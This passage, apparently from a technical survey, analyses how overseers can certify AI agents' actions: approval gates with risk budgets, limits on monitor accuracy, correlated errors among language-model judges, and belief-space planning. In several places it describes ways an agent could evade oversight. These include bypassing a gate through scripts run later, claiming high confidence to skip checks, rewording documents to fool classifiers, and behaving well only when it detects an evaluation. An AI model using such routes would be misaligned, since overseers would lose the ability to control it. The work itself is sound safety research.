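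Keeping a record helps when all the attempts reveal the same hidden fact, but less when each proposal is a different action with its own danger. If the overseer knows that the agent will make at most ten proposals, they can divide the 5% risk budget equally and check each proposal against a 0.5% limit. But a language model can write an almost unlimited number of different commands, so an equal share of the budget for each would be close to zero.

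### Why the whole approved set must be sound

Wan and colleagues solve this by judging the gate on the complete set of actions it would approve, which it fixes before each decision. An action is "viable" in a given state if it does no harm there and leaves the fallback usable. The approved set is sound if every action in it is viable in the true state. Otherwise the gate fails, whether or not the agent proposes one of the unviable actions.

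Their theorem states that the probability of this failure equals the highest probability with which any agent could get a non-viable action carried out. The proof has two halves:

- An agent can't do worse than the failure probability. The system carries out only proposals from the approved set, so if it carries out a non-viable one, the set must have contained it.
- Some agent does reach it. Imagine an agent that knows the true state and the approved set, and picks a non-viable action from the set whenever there is one. It succeeds every time the gate fails.

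A limit that holds for every possible agent is therefore equivalent to a limit on the probability that the whole set is unsound. In the example with ten independent checks, each check has an error rate of 5%, but the set they produce is unsound 40% of the time. The theorem concerns the approval of non-viable actions, and carrying one out does not always cause harm. Soundness is therefore sufficient for safety, given a working fallback, but not necessary.

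To make the set of approved actions sound, the gate can first use its observations to construct a confidence set, a collection of states that contains the true one with high probability. It then approves only actions that are viable in every state in the confidence set. If the confidence set contains the true state, every approval is correct. The probability of any wrong approval is therefore at most the probability that the confidence set misses the true state, however many proposals the agent makes.

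Suppose an agent is clearing space on a server with 1,000 folders, one of which holds the only copy of a customer database. The overseer doesn't know which, but has a method that narrows it down to three candidates and includes the right one in at least 99.9% of cases, wherever it is. The gate then approves deletions only in the other 997 folders. The agent can make as many proposals as it likes, and the chance of losing the database is still at most 0.1%. Better observations would narrow the candidates further and let the agent delete more. If no action were viable in all the remaining states, the gate would switch to the fallback. (The same paper proves that no gate can be both reliable and useful when safe and unsafe states look too much alike.)

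### Adding up the total

For a whole period, Wan and colleagues limit the probability of harm to the sum of three terms. The figures in the last column are an illustration for a limit of 0.1% over 100 steps:

| Term | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ, the state estimate | At some step, the confidence set doesn't contain the true state | 0.05% |
| Σεₜ, the approval step | The gate approves an action that isn't viable in every state in the confidence set | 0% |
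| η, the design-time certificate | The safety argument for viable actions and the fallback turns out to be wrong | 0.05% |

If none of these failures occurs, every action is either viable or a switch to a fallback that still works, and the certificate rules out harm. Harm therefore requires at least one of them, so by Boole's inequality its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The middle term is zero if the gate uses a fixed calculation that always enforces the rule, such as comparing a folder's name with the list of candidates. If the gate instead tested actions by random simulation, with a 0.001% chance of error at each of the 100 steps, this term would add 0.1% and double the total. A language-model classifier that always gave the same answer to the same input would not make the term zero either, because it could still approve an action that isn't viable in every remaining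 state.

The first term is easy to underestimate because it covers the whole period and all the hidden facts together. A 0.05% chance of error at each of 100 steps could bring it to 5%. An overseer who estimates 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% interval, has only a 51% chance that all the intervals contain the true values.

### What the guarantee assumes about the agent

An overseer with such a gate can retrain or replace the agent, even mid-run, without redoing the safety argument. The gate will refuse more proposals from a worse agent, but the limit on harm stays the same. This is useful for AI systems because developers release new versions much faster than anyone could certify them.

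The guarantee depends on the agent having no way around the gate, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass assumption. One part of this assumption is that the agent can act only through approved proposals. If it can act directly with a probability of 10%, the risk is at least a tenth of the rate at which it chooses harmful actions, and that rate could have any value. For a programming agent, a bypass might be a script that it is allowed to write at one step and that another program runs later.

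The agent must also be unable to enlarge the approved set through anything it tells the gate. If the gate skipped the check whenever the agent reported high confidence, a deceptive agent could avoid the check by claiming to be confident. The gate may still use the agent's suggestions to shrink the set, since removing actions can't make the gate unsound.

The confidence set also has to be reliable whichever agent makes the proposals, a condition that is harder to meet in AI oversight. A conformal threshold calibrated on recordings of one agent doesn't satisfy it. In the folder example, the method for locating the database would have to work even if the agent could rename folders.

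The gate also needs a list of the viable actions in each state. This is feasible for deletions in named folders or payments below a limit, but nobody has one for arbitrary computer code. Where such a list is feasible, the overseer doesn't have to infer the agent's goals, so the hidden state only needs to describe the files, permissions and accounts that the agent can affect.

### Joint risk from several uncertain classifiers

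Much of an overseer's evidence about files and messages comes from classifiers that give probabilities. A simple gate turns each probability into a yes or no before applying its rules. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* how this can hide a risk.

In their example, an agent wants to send information to an outside service, and the rules forbid this if any earlier message refers to a certain company. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of referring to it and another a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50% for each message, both count as harmless and the gate approves the action. But by Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one refers to the company could be as high as 70%. It would be 59% if the two were independent, and could be as low as 45% if the second message referred to the company only when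 the first did. An overseer with a limit of 50% can't show that the action meets it, so a cautious gate should block the action.

Boole's inequality covers cases where any one of several failures is enough to cause harm. Some harms require two things to go wrong together, and then the probability of harm is at most the smaller of their two probabilities. In another example from the paper, which combines both rules, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

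- File A causes a leak only if it is sensitive and the tool fails, so its contribution is at most 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%.
- File B causes a leak if it is sensitive, which adds at most 20%.
- The total risk is therefore at most 30%.

If all three facts were independent, the risk would be 27.2%, and a gate that blocks at 30% would let the file through. With a 50% threshold on each fact, file A would count as sensitive, file B as clean and the tool as working, so the calculated risk would be zero.

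Assuming independence can produce a much larger error than this, as it did for repeated monitor readings. If the agent runs the same removal tool twice and each run fails 10% of the time, multiplying the failure rates gives a 1% chance that both runs fail, but the true figure could be 10%. Adding a second monitor doesn't lower the guaranteed limit either, unless the overseer knows something about how the two monitors' errors are related.

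For longer chains of actions, Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the worst case by optimisation. The exact method assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts, choosing the probabilities that make a leak most likely while still agreeing with the classifiers' figures and the rules for how data moves between files. The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so the method soon becomes too slow.

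Their faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It requires these probabilities to meet conditions that hold for every real probability distribution, but some combinations that no distribution could produce also meet them. Because the search includes these impossible combinations as well as all the possible ones, the highest risk it finds can be too high but never too low.

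They tested this on recorded actions of AI agents from two benchmarks, Intercode and ATBench. An action counted as one to block if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. On Intercode with a limit of 50%, a gate with a separate threshold for each fact missed 30% of the actions it should have blocked, as did a simulation that assumed independence. The faster method missed none, but the mathematics guarantees that, so the more informative result is that it rarely blocked too much. On the two benchmarks, the exact calculation would also have blocked at least 98% of the actions that the faster method blocked. The faster method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

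The simulation also missed some cases because the classifiers gave their probabilities as ranges, and it drew values from the whole range instead of using the upper end. When it used the upper end, it missed 17%. Assuming independence can also make a gate too strict. In another test, the gate was given the information that the files tended to be sensitive together, which makes it less likely that at least one is sensitive. With a limit of 20%, only 61% of the actions blocked by the simulation should have been blocked, compared with 98% for the faster method.

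In these tests, the approximation is close to the exact worst case, but the researchers generated the classifiers' probability ranges at random, so the tests don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent. The limits of 20% to 80% are also far above what an overseer would accept for serious harm. At a limit of 0.1%, a single file with a 2% chance of being sensitive would block the action.

The worst-case bound becomes less informative as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the probability of merging at least one sensitive file is 100%, although the probability would be 64% if the files were independent. An overseer can lower this bound only by learning more about the files or about how the classifier's errors are related.

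Repeated proposals are a problem here too. When the gate blocks an action, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. Rewording a document until the classifier's score drops may leave it just as sensitive, and the error rate that the overseer measured in testing no longer applies to that score. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect the error rates in this way, for instance because the classifier receives only trusted inputs or is robust to such rewording. They leave it to others to check whether this holds for a particular classifier.

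## The errors that overlapping observations make unavoidable

The overseer in the running example approves 10% of unsafe runs and refuses 5% of safe ones. A better decision rule might lower these rates, but no rule can bring both to zero, because some unsafe runs produce the same observations as safe ones and the overseer has to treat them alike. The total variation distance δ measures how much the observations from safe and unsafe runs differ, and it sets a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates.

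### The α + β + δ bound

Wan and colleagues prove the limit for a single decision. Take an action that is safe in state x and unsafe in state x′, such as deleting a folder that may hold the only copy of a database. The proof needs three facts about the event "the gate approves the action":

- in state x, its probability is 1 − β, because β is the chance of refusing a safe action;
- in state x′, its probability is α, because α is the chance of approving an unsafe one;
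- these two probabilities differ by at most δ, because approval depends only on the observations, and δ is the largest difference for any such event.

So (1 − β) − α ≤ δ, which rearranges to

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof makes no assumption about how the gate decides. The bound therefore applies equally to a human reviewer, a neural network and a rule that tosses a coin. (Wan and his co-authors define α more strictly, as the chance that the approved set contains any unsafe action. That chance is at least as large as the chance of approving this particular one, so the inequality still holds.)

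In the running example, 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.85 = 1, so approving clean runs and refusing flagged ones already minimizes the sum of the two error rates. An overseer could halve α by refusing half of the clean runs at random, but this would raise β from 5% to 52.5%.

The bound also sets a requirement on the observations. An overseer who wants at most 0.1% false admissions and 5% false refusals needs a δ of at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.05 = 0.949. If the observations give a smaller δ, improving the monitor cannot bring both error rates within those limits.

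Measured error rates also give a lower bound on the quality of the observations. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code had an α of 6.6% and a β of 8.5% on the test sets, so the δ of its input on those sets was at least 0.849, ignoring sampling error.

When there are many safe and unsafe states, an overseer who guarantees an α and a β for every state must meet the bound for the safe and unsafe states that are hardest to tell apart. If the guarantee covers only averages, δ measures the difference between the average distribution of observations from unsafe runs and the average from safe runs. This δ can be high even when one kind of unsafe run looks exactly like a safe run.

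### Ceilings on accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe cases a monitor catches and the share of safe cases it lets through. That makes it 1 − (α + β)/2. Since α + β is at least 1 − δ, balanced accuracy is at most

½ + δ/2

The ceiling in the running example is 92.5%, and the monitor reaches it. Xu uses the same ceiling to judge language-model monitors, many of which fall far below it.

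A rule that approves when the observation is more probable in the safe state than in the unsafe one, and refuses otherwise, always reaches the ceiling. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a lemma by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. To apply the rule, however, the overseer has to know the observation's distribution in both states, and for a language model these distributions can only be estimated.

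Researchers often report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a random unsafe case a higher score than a random safe one. It equals the area under the curve of the monitor's catch rate against its false alarm rate. Since the catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most δ, and can't exceed 1, the AUROC is at most ½ + δ − δ²/2. If δ is 0.1, this limit is 0.595, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives this limit for detectors of machine-written text and shows that some pairs of distributions attain it. The paper concludes that reliable detection becomes impossible as language models write more like people.

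### Repeated readings

Chakraborty and his co-authors replied that this conclusion assumes a single text. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can collect many posts. If the posts are independent and δ for a single post isn't zero, δ for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts are added. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the value for a single post, so halving δ roughly quadruples the number needed. In one of their experiments, giving a detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

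The reply works because all the posts have the same author. An overseer can pool readings in the same way if the hidden state belongs to the model and persists across runs. But if an attacker hijacks individual runs, the overseer learns nothing about the current run from the others and is limited to the readings they can take before the agent does something irreversible.

The table shows how independent repetition affects the monitor in the running example. The last column gives the lowest false refusal rate that any rule, including one that sometimes decides at random, can achieve while keeping false admissions at or below 0.1%.

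| Readings | δ | Smallest possible α + β | Lowest β with α ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 15.0% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 0.893 | 10.8% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 0.965 | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

A δ of at least 0.949 is necessary to meet the target but not sufficient, because the rule that minimises α + β may still leave one of the two errors too high. With three readings, δ is already above 0.949, but that rule approves runs with at most one flag, which gives an α of 2.8% and a β of 0.7%. To bring α within the target, the overseer would have to refuse 14.3% of safe runs. The overseer needs five readings to meet the whole target. Approving runs with at most one flag then gives an α of 0.05% and a β of 2.3%.

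Many monitors return a score instead of a flag. Suppose the scores have normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation in both states, and unsafe runs score higher on average. To keep α at 0.1%, the overseer must set the refusal threshold at least 3.09 standard deviations below the unsafe average. To keep β at 5%, the threshold must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above the safe average. The two averages must therefore be at least about 4.74 standard deviations apart. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition is exact for normal noise. If both error rates may be 5%, a separation of 3.29 standard deviations is enough.

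A single reading is unlikely to separate the states that well. Suppose the averages differ by only 0.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.2. Averaging n independent readings leaves the difference unchanged and divides the noise by √n, so the separation becomes 0.5 × √n. It reaches 4.74 at n = 90. (The α + β + δ bound alone would only show that at least 61 readings are necessary.)

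The overseer needs more readings if a run can be unsafe in several ways, each with its own test. An unsafe run only has to fail the test for its own kind of danger, so each test can use the full α of 0.1%. But a safe run has to pass every test, so the tests must split the 5% allowed for false refusals. With ten tests, a separation of 5.67 standard deviations for each kind of danger is enough, which takes 129 readings instead of 90.

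### Readings with shared errors

All of these figures assume independent noise. If the noise in any two readings has a correlation of ρ, then n readings reduce the noise of the average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. In the example with 0.5 standard deviations per reading, a correlation of just 1% raises the number of readings needed from 90 to about 860. Above about 1.1%, no number is enough.

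The errors of language models that judge the same material are much more correlated than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same sort could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

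Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. These models come from three companies, and errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

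The errors of these leading models had little correlation with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces noise, not how accurate each judge is, so an overseer can't choose a panel by that number alone.

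These correlations come from judgments of sentences and answers, so an overseer would have to measure the correlation for dangerous actions separately. But the 90-reading example would work only if that correlation were less than a thirtieth of Kohli's.

### When two states look the same

If δ is zero, repetition doesn't help even with independent noise. The bound becomes α + β ≥ 1, so an overseer who wants at most 0.1% false admissions must refuse at least 99.9% of safe actions. Wan and colleagues show that this holds for any number of observations and any strategy for choosing them, as long as no available observation differs between the two states. The underlying idea, which they credit to control theorists of the 1980s, is that a supervisor can't make different decisions after sequences of events it can't tell apart.

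Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the idea to language models that may be able to recognise a test. One model behaves well everywhere, while another behaves well only when it detects signs of an evaluation. If both behave identically throughout the test, δ is zero for everything the evaluator sees, and good results can't show which model they have. The result is conditional, because it assumes that such a two-faced model is possible and that the evaluator sees only behaviour. To show that ordinary training can produce one, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. (What an overseer can still conclude from clean tests is a separate question, treated later.)

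Xu warns against confusing δ = 0 with the weaker claim that no single transcript proves a leak. The weaker claim holds because, for any transcript in which an assistant gives a customer a plausible address, one can imagine a system that looked it up correctly and another that leaked it from someone else's account. But two particular systems may still produce such transcripts with different frequencies, in which case δ is above zero and statistical evidence can accumulate.

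The opposite mistake is to conclude that an action can be certified because two particular states are easy to tell apart. Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 from two accounts, and the overseer sees only the first. If the agent has spent either nothing from both accounts or $600 from each, the overseer can tell which by checking the first account once. But if the agent could have spent any amount from the second account, the overseer can't establish that the total is within the limit, however often it checks the first. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* proves a general version for noisy linear measurements. When the measurements miss part of what a safety limit depends on, taking more of them can make two chosen states almost perfectly distinguishable while certification stays impossible.

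### The task-relevant information bound

The bounds so far concern one action and two states. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives an upper bound on what any policy can achieve with a given sensor on a whole task. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound combines R⊥, the best expected reward for a policy that ignores the sensor, with I, the mutual information between state and observation. Mutual information measures how much the distribution of observations in each state differs from the overall distribution, averaged over the states.

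The derivation compares the real sensor with a disconnected one:

1. Take any policy, and let R be its expected reward with the real sensor.
2. Replace the sensor's readings with random ones drawn from their overall distribution, whatever the state. Call the policy's expected reward R̃. Since these readings carry no information, R̃ can't exceed R⊥.
3. Treat each reward as the probability of winning a bet. The policy then wins with probability R in the real set-up and R̃ in the disconnected one. The result of the bet can't distinguish the two set-ups better than the states and readings that produced it, so kl(R, R̃) ≤ I, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
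4. R is therefore at most the largest p for which kl(p, R⊥) ≤ I.

Suppose the overseer in the running example gets a reward of 1 for each correct decision, and half of all runs are unsafe. Without the monitor, the overseer would be right half the time, so R⊥ = 0.5. The monitor's reading carries 0.430 nats of information (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms). The largest p that satisfies the condition is 0.926, just above the 0.925 that the monitor achieves.

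Majumdar and his co-authors allow other measures of difference in place of kl and I. With total variation distance, their bound in this example is exactly ½ + δ/2, so the balanced-accuracy ceiling is a special case of it.

For tasks with several steps, they work backwards from the last step, applying the one-step bound at each step. They test this on the "lava problem", in which a robot in a row of five cells has to reach a goal in the third cell without entering lava in the fifth. It starts in any of the other four cells with equal probability. Over five time steps, it earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 for each step in the lava and 0.1 for each step elsewhere.

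A robot can reach the goal from any starting cell without using its sensor, by going left once and then right twice. This earns 3.425 on average. When the sensor reports cells completely at random, the bound is 3.5, so using the sensor could not gain much. Even a perfect sensor would raise the average only to 4.1. Likewise, how much an overseer needs to see depends on how well they could do without seeing anything. If they can give the agent a routine that is safe from every starting point, they lose little by having a poor monitor.

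The bound can also show that one sensor is worse than another for a given task, whatever software processes its readings. In one simulation, a robot used a noisy depth sensor to choose a path between obstacles, and the reward was the probability of avoiding a collision. With readings in only 5 directions, the bound was 0.79 (calculated from random samples and holding with 95% confidence), so any controller would collide at least 21% of the time. With readings in 50 directions, a trained neural network achieved about 0.86, which no controller with the 5-direction sensor can match. An overseer could make the same argument for reading activations as well as transcripts if a monitor using both exceeded the bound for transcripts alone. But calculating the bound requires a model of how observations depend on the hidden state.

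The 2022 method also needs bounded rewards and a finite set of actions, and its bound can be far too loose over several steps because it calculates the sensor's information as if no controller were using the sensor. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) note that a good controller keeps the system within a narrow range of states, so the sensor provides less information. They therefore start from a candidate value for the cost, calculate how much information a sensor could supply to a controller that achieves it, and find the value at which the two are consistent. No controller can have an expected cost below that value. On a simple problem with a known solution and moderate noise, this bound was more than 80% of the true minimum cost. In a simulated car-tracking task, it remained useful at noise levels where a bound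 based on the uncontrolled system gave no information.

### Staying safe without resolving the ambiguity

The α + β + δ bound applies only to an action that is safe in one possible state and unsafe in another. An overseer who can't tell the states apart can still avoid such actions. Take the user who writes "clean up the PR" and may or may not want the agent to overwrite a shared branch's history. If the transcript would be the same either way, the overseer has three options, according to Wan and colleagues:

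- Exclude the bad state by design. If the server keeps a copy of every old version, the agent can't destroy anyone's work, and it no longer matters whether the user consented to losing it.
- Take only actions that are safe in both states. The agent can put the cleaned-up version on a new branch and leave the old one alone.
- Use the fallback. If every useful action is unsafe in one of the states, the agent stops and a separately verified safe mode takes over.

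All of these options are consistent with the bound. With the second, for example, the gate never approves overwriting, so α is 0 and β is 100% for that action. Blocking an action matters less when another action does nearly the same job, as the new branch does here, and more when the ambiguous action is the whole task, such as sending a payment that may be fraudulent.

The first option depends on the system's design, because the overseer has to be sure that the copies exist and that the agent can't delete them. Any doubt about this belongs in the design-time term of the risk budget. The fallback also needs its own evidence of safety, because stopping a database migration halfway could do more damage than finishing it. Asking the user what they meant is different, because it gives the overseer a new observation, which may increase δ.

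The overseer is limited to these options only if they must guard against every state they can't rule out. Under a chance constraint, they can also approve the action despite the ambiguity, as long as the bad state is improbable enough.

### What a prior changes

One can object that the α + β + δ bound is too pessimistic, because it treats a bad state as seriously as a good one even if it almost never occurs. With a prior, the overseer can put a limit ε on the overall chance of harm instead. If a fraction π of runs is unsafe, the chance of harm is πα, so α may be as high as ε/π. The requirement on the observations becomes

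δ ≥ 1 − β − ε/π

For ε = 0.1% and β = 5%, this gives:

| Share of runs that are unsafe | Highest permitted α | Lowest possible δ |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so α itself must be at most 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.949 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.94 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The monitor in the running example is just good enough when the prior is 1%, and the overseer doesn't need a monitor when the prior is 0.1%.

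A blind spot can also be tolerable if the prior probability of an unsafe run is low. Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe, and one in ten of those looks exactly like a safe run. An overseer who approves 95% of safe runs will also approve 95% of these lookalikes, so the blind spot causes harm in 1% × 10% × 95% = 0.095% of runs. The total stays within a 0.1% limit on harmful runs if the monitor catches over 99.4% of the other unsafe runs. To meet a 0.01% limit, the overseer would have to refuse about 90% of safe runs.

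The objection is therefore sound when the prior is a known frequency, but it fails against an attacker, who has an incentive to choose the kind of attack that looks most like normal work. If all the unsafe runs in the last example were inconspicuous, the chance of harm would rise from 0.1% to 0.95%, even though unsafe runs were no more common. To rely on a prior, the overseer has to know how often each kind of unsafe run occurs, and the kinds that look like safe runs are the hardest to count.

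## Choosing what to observe before acting

The overseer in the running example has taken each reading as it came, but overseers can often choose what to look at next. They might run a second monitor, open a log file, ask the user to clarify a request, or test the agent in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). Belief-space planning treats these checks as actions. The planner scores each action by its effect on the world and by what it will reveal, because a reading that changes the belief can make a later action permissible.

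### Paying for a second reading

Suppose the overseer may approve a run only if their belief that it is unsafe is at most 0.05%. One clean reading leaves that belief at 0.106%, which is too high, but a second, independent clean reading lowers it to 0.011%, so the agent may proceed. Of the 9,415 runs in 10,000 that pass the first reading, 8,936 also pass the second, so running the second check leads to approval 94.9% of the time.

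To decide whether the check is worth its price, let a safely completed run count as 1 and let each reading cost c. The best expected value V(b) from a belief b in "unsafe" is then the largest of:

- 0, for refusing the run;
- 1 − b, for approving it, which is an option only if b is at most 0.05%;
- −c + Σₒ Pr(o | b) × V(bₒ), for taking another reading, where bₒ is the belief after reading o.

After one clean reading, a second is worth 0.949 − c, where c is the value lost by taking a reading, as a fraction of the value of a completed run. Before any reading, the plan to read twice and approve if both readings are clean is worth 0.893 − 1.94c. This is positive when c is less than 0.46, so the overseer should start checking if c is below that threshold.

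The planner has to look at least two readings ahead to find this plan. No single reading can lower the belief from 1% to below 0.05%, so a planner that looked only one reading ahead would find no benefit to offset the reading's penalty and would refuse every run. After a flag, the planner has to look at least three readings ahead. Three clean readings would lower the belief from 15.4% to 0.021%, and 73% of flagged runs would pass all three. Taking more readings after a flag is worthwhile if the penalty for each is less than 28% of the reward for a completed run, provided that the monitor's false flags are also independent.

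*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) states as a theorem that an extra reading can't hurt an ideal overseer who is free to ignore it. The overseer loses that freedom if it must refuse every run whose probability of being unsafe, given all the readings so far, is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.15%, the overseer could approve after one clean reading. A second reading would then stop 9 of the 10 remaining unsafe runs, but it would also force the overseer to refuse 470 safe ones. Even if the second reading took no time or resources, it would be worthwhile only if preventing one harmful run were worth losing about 52 completed runs.

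### When the second reading shares the first one's errors

If the second reading repeats the first, the belief stays at 0.106% and the overseer learns nothing from it. For cases between repetition and independence, let ρ be the correlation between the two readings' errors, taken to be the same for unsafe runs as for safe ones. An unsafe run that has passed the first reading then passes the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9ρ, and a safe one with probability 0.95 + 0.05ρ. The table applies these formulas to correlations that researchers have measured between language models acting as judges.

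| Correlation | Where it comes from | Belief after two clean readings | Chance that the second check leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent readings | 0.011% | 94.9% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.032% | 96.0% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.049% | 96.9% |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.066% | 0% |
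| 1 | The same reading twice | 0.106% | 0% |

The second check stops being useful at a correlation of about 0.40, and a more independent reading is hard to find. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and using them in sequence brought only small gains. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowers the correlation to 0.07, but the small models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were right only about 66% of the time. If a second monitor caught 66% of unsafe runs and cleared 66% of safe ones, two clean readings would leave the belief at 0.055%, slightly over the limit, even with fully independent errors.

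The readings alone can't show how much error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so contradictions reveal some errors even when the correct answers are unknown. Checking for contradictions misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

The overseer therefore has to test the second monitor on unsafe runs that the first one missed. If the second monitor clears 95% of safe runs, it must miss no more than about 45% of these unsafe runs. In the earlier test, the first monitor missed only five of 50 unsafe runs. Even if the second monitor caught all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such runs would be 45%, which is borderline.

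### Planning with the most likely observation

A planner can list every future belief when there are only two possible readings, but a robot's sensor can return any number, so there are too many possible beliefs to list. In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, Platt, Tedrake and colleagues (2010) avoid this problem by planning as if every future reading will be the most likely one. They represent the belief as a normal distribution with a mean (the estimated position) and a spread. The most likely reading matches the estimate, so in the plan the mean changes only with the robot's commands. The spread shrinks depending on how good the sensor is at each place along the way. The planner can therefore predict future beliefs and use ordinary planning methods to steer them.

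Their test problem has become a standard one. A robot has to reach the point (0, 0) without knowing exactly where it is, and its sensor works best in the light at x = 5. Its initial estimate puts it near (2, 2), but it is really at (2.5, 0). The planned path first leads away from the goal to the light, stays there while the uncertainty about the robot's position shrinks, and then returns. A planner that assumed the most likely *state* was the true one would never make this detour, because it would have no uncertainty to reduce. In the running example, such a planner would assume that every run is safe and approve it without a reading.

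During execution, the robot updates its belief with the readings it actually gets. If the estimate drifts too far from the plan, the robot replans from its current belief. Platt and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include bounded readings and predictable motion, the robot replans only a finite number of times. Every surprise large enough to force a new plan also shrinks the spread of the belief by at least a fixed amount, until no reading can force another new plan.

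The method can't hedge against unlikely but terrible outcomes, a limitation Platt and colleagues acknowledge for this whole family of planners. Suppose an overseer could not read the monitor until halfway through a database migration. The most likely reading is clean, so the planner would start the migration. In 5.85% of cases the monitor would then flag a half-migrated database, and a new plan might come too late.

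A normal distribution can also describe the belief poorly. In *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping*, Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues (2011) warn that assuming beliefs are normally distributed can lead to large errors. For instance, if a user either did or did not consent to a deletion, a bell curve centred between the two answers describes neither.

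### Searching a tree of beliefs

Bry and Roy (2011), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Belief Trees for Motion Planning Under Uncertainty*, drop the assumption about the most likely reading and add a chance constraint. They track the spread of the error that will remain in the robot's estimate and the spread, at planning time, of what that estimate could be. A measurement reduces the first spread and increases the second by the same amount. The total falls only afterwards, as the controller uses the better estimate to steer back to the planned path. Similarly, a reading in the running example reduces harm only because the overseer then refuses flagged runs.

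The algorithm builds a graph of positions joined by short trajectories. At each position it stores one or more beliefs, each with its two spreads, the cost of getting there and the route taken. It starts with the initial position and belief, and then works as follows:

1. Pick a random position and try to connect it to the nearest one in the graph. Keep it only if at least one belief stored at that nearest position can travel along the connection without breaking the risk limit.
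2. Connect the new position to others nearby, in both directions, and put the beliefs stored at those positions in a queue.
3. Take the cheapest belief from the queue and carry it along each outgoing connection, calculating how both spreads change. Discard the result if the chance of a collision exceeds the limit at any step.
4. Compare each arriving belief with those already stored at its destination. Discard it if a stored belief has a lower cost and is smaller in both spreads. Otherwise store it, add it to the queue, and delete any stored belief that it beats on all three counts.
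5. When the queue is empty, go back to the first step.

The fourth step lets the planner consider gathering information. Ordinary route planners keep only the shortest route to each place. This planner also keeps a longer route if it arrives with less uncertainty, because that route may be the only one that can safely continue through a narrow gap. Similarly, after the overseer gets one clean reading, the planner has to keep both the option of stopping there and the option of taking an independent second reading, which takes more effort but leads to a lower belief. It can discard the option of rereading the same monitor, since the extra effort would leave the belief unchanged.

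In one simulation, the robot could take measurements only in a region away from the goal, and the direct route carried too high a risk of collision. An older method that kept only one route to each position found no acceptable path, because its routes to the gap had not passed through the measurement region. Bry and Roy's algorithm soon found a detour through that region, then shortened the detour as it added more positions.

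The algorithm provably converges on the best path as the number of positions grows without limit. The proof assumes that the robot's motion and sensors are exactly linear near the planned path and that the planner can predict how noisy each measurement will be. The risk limit applies to each moment separately, so it isn't a guarantee over the whole horizon.

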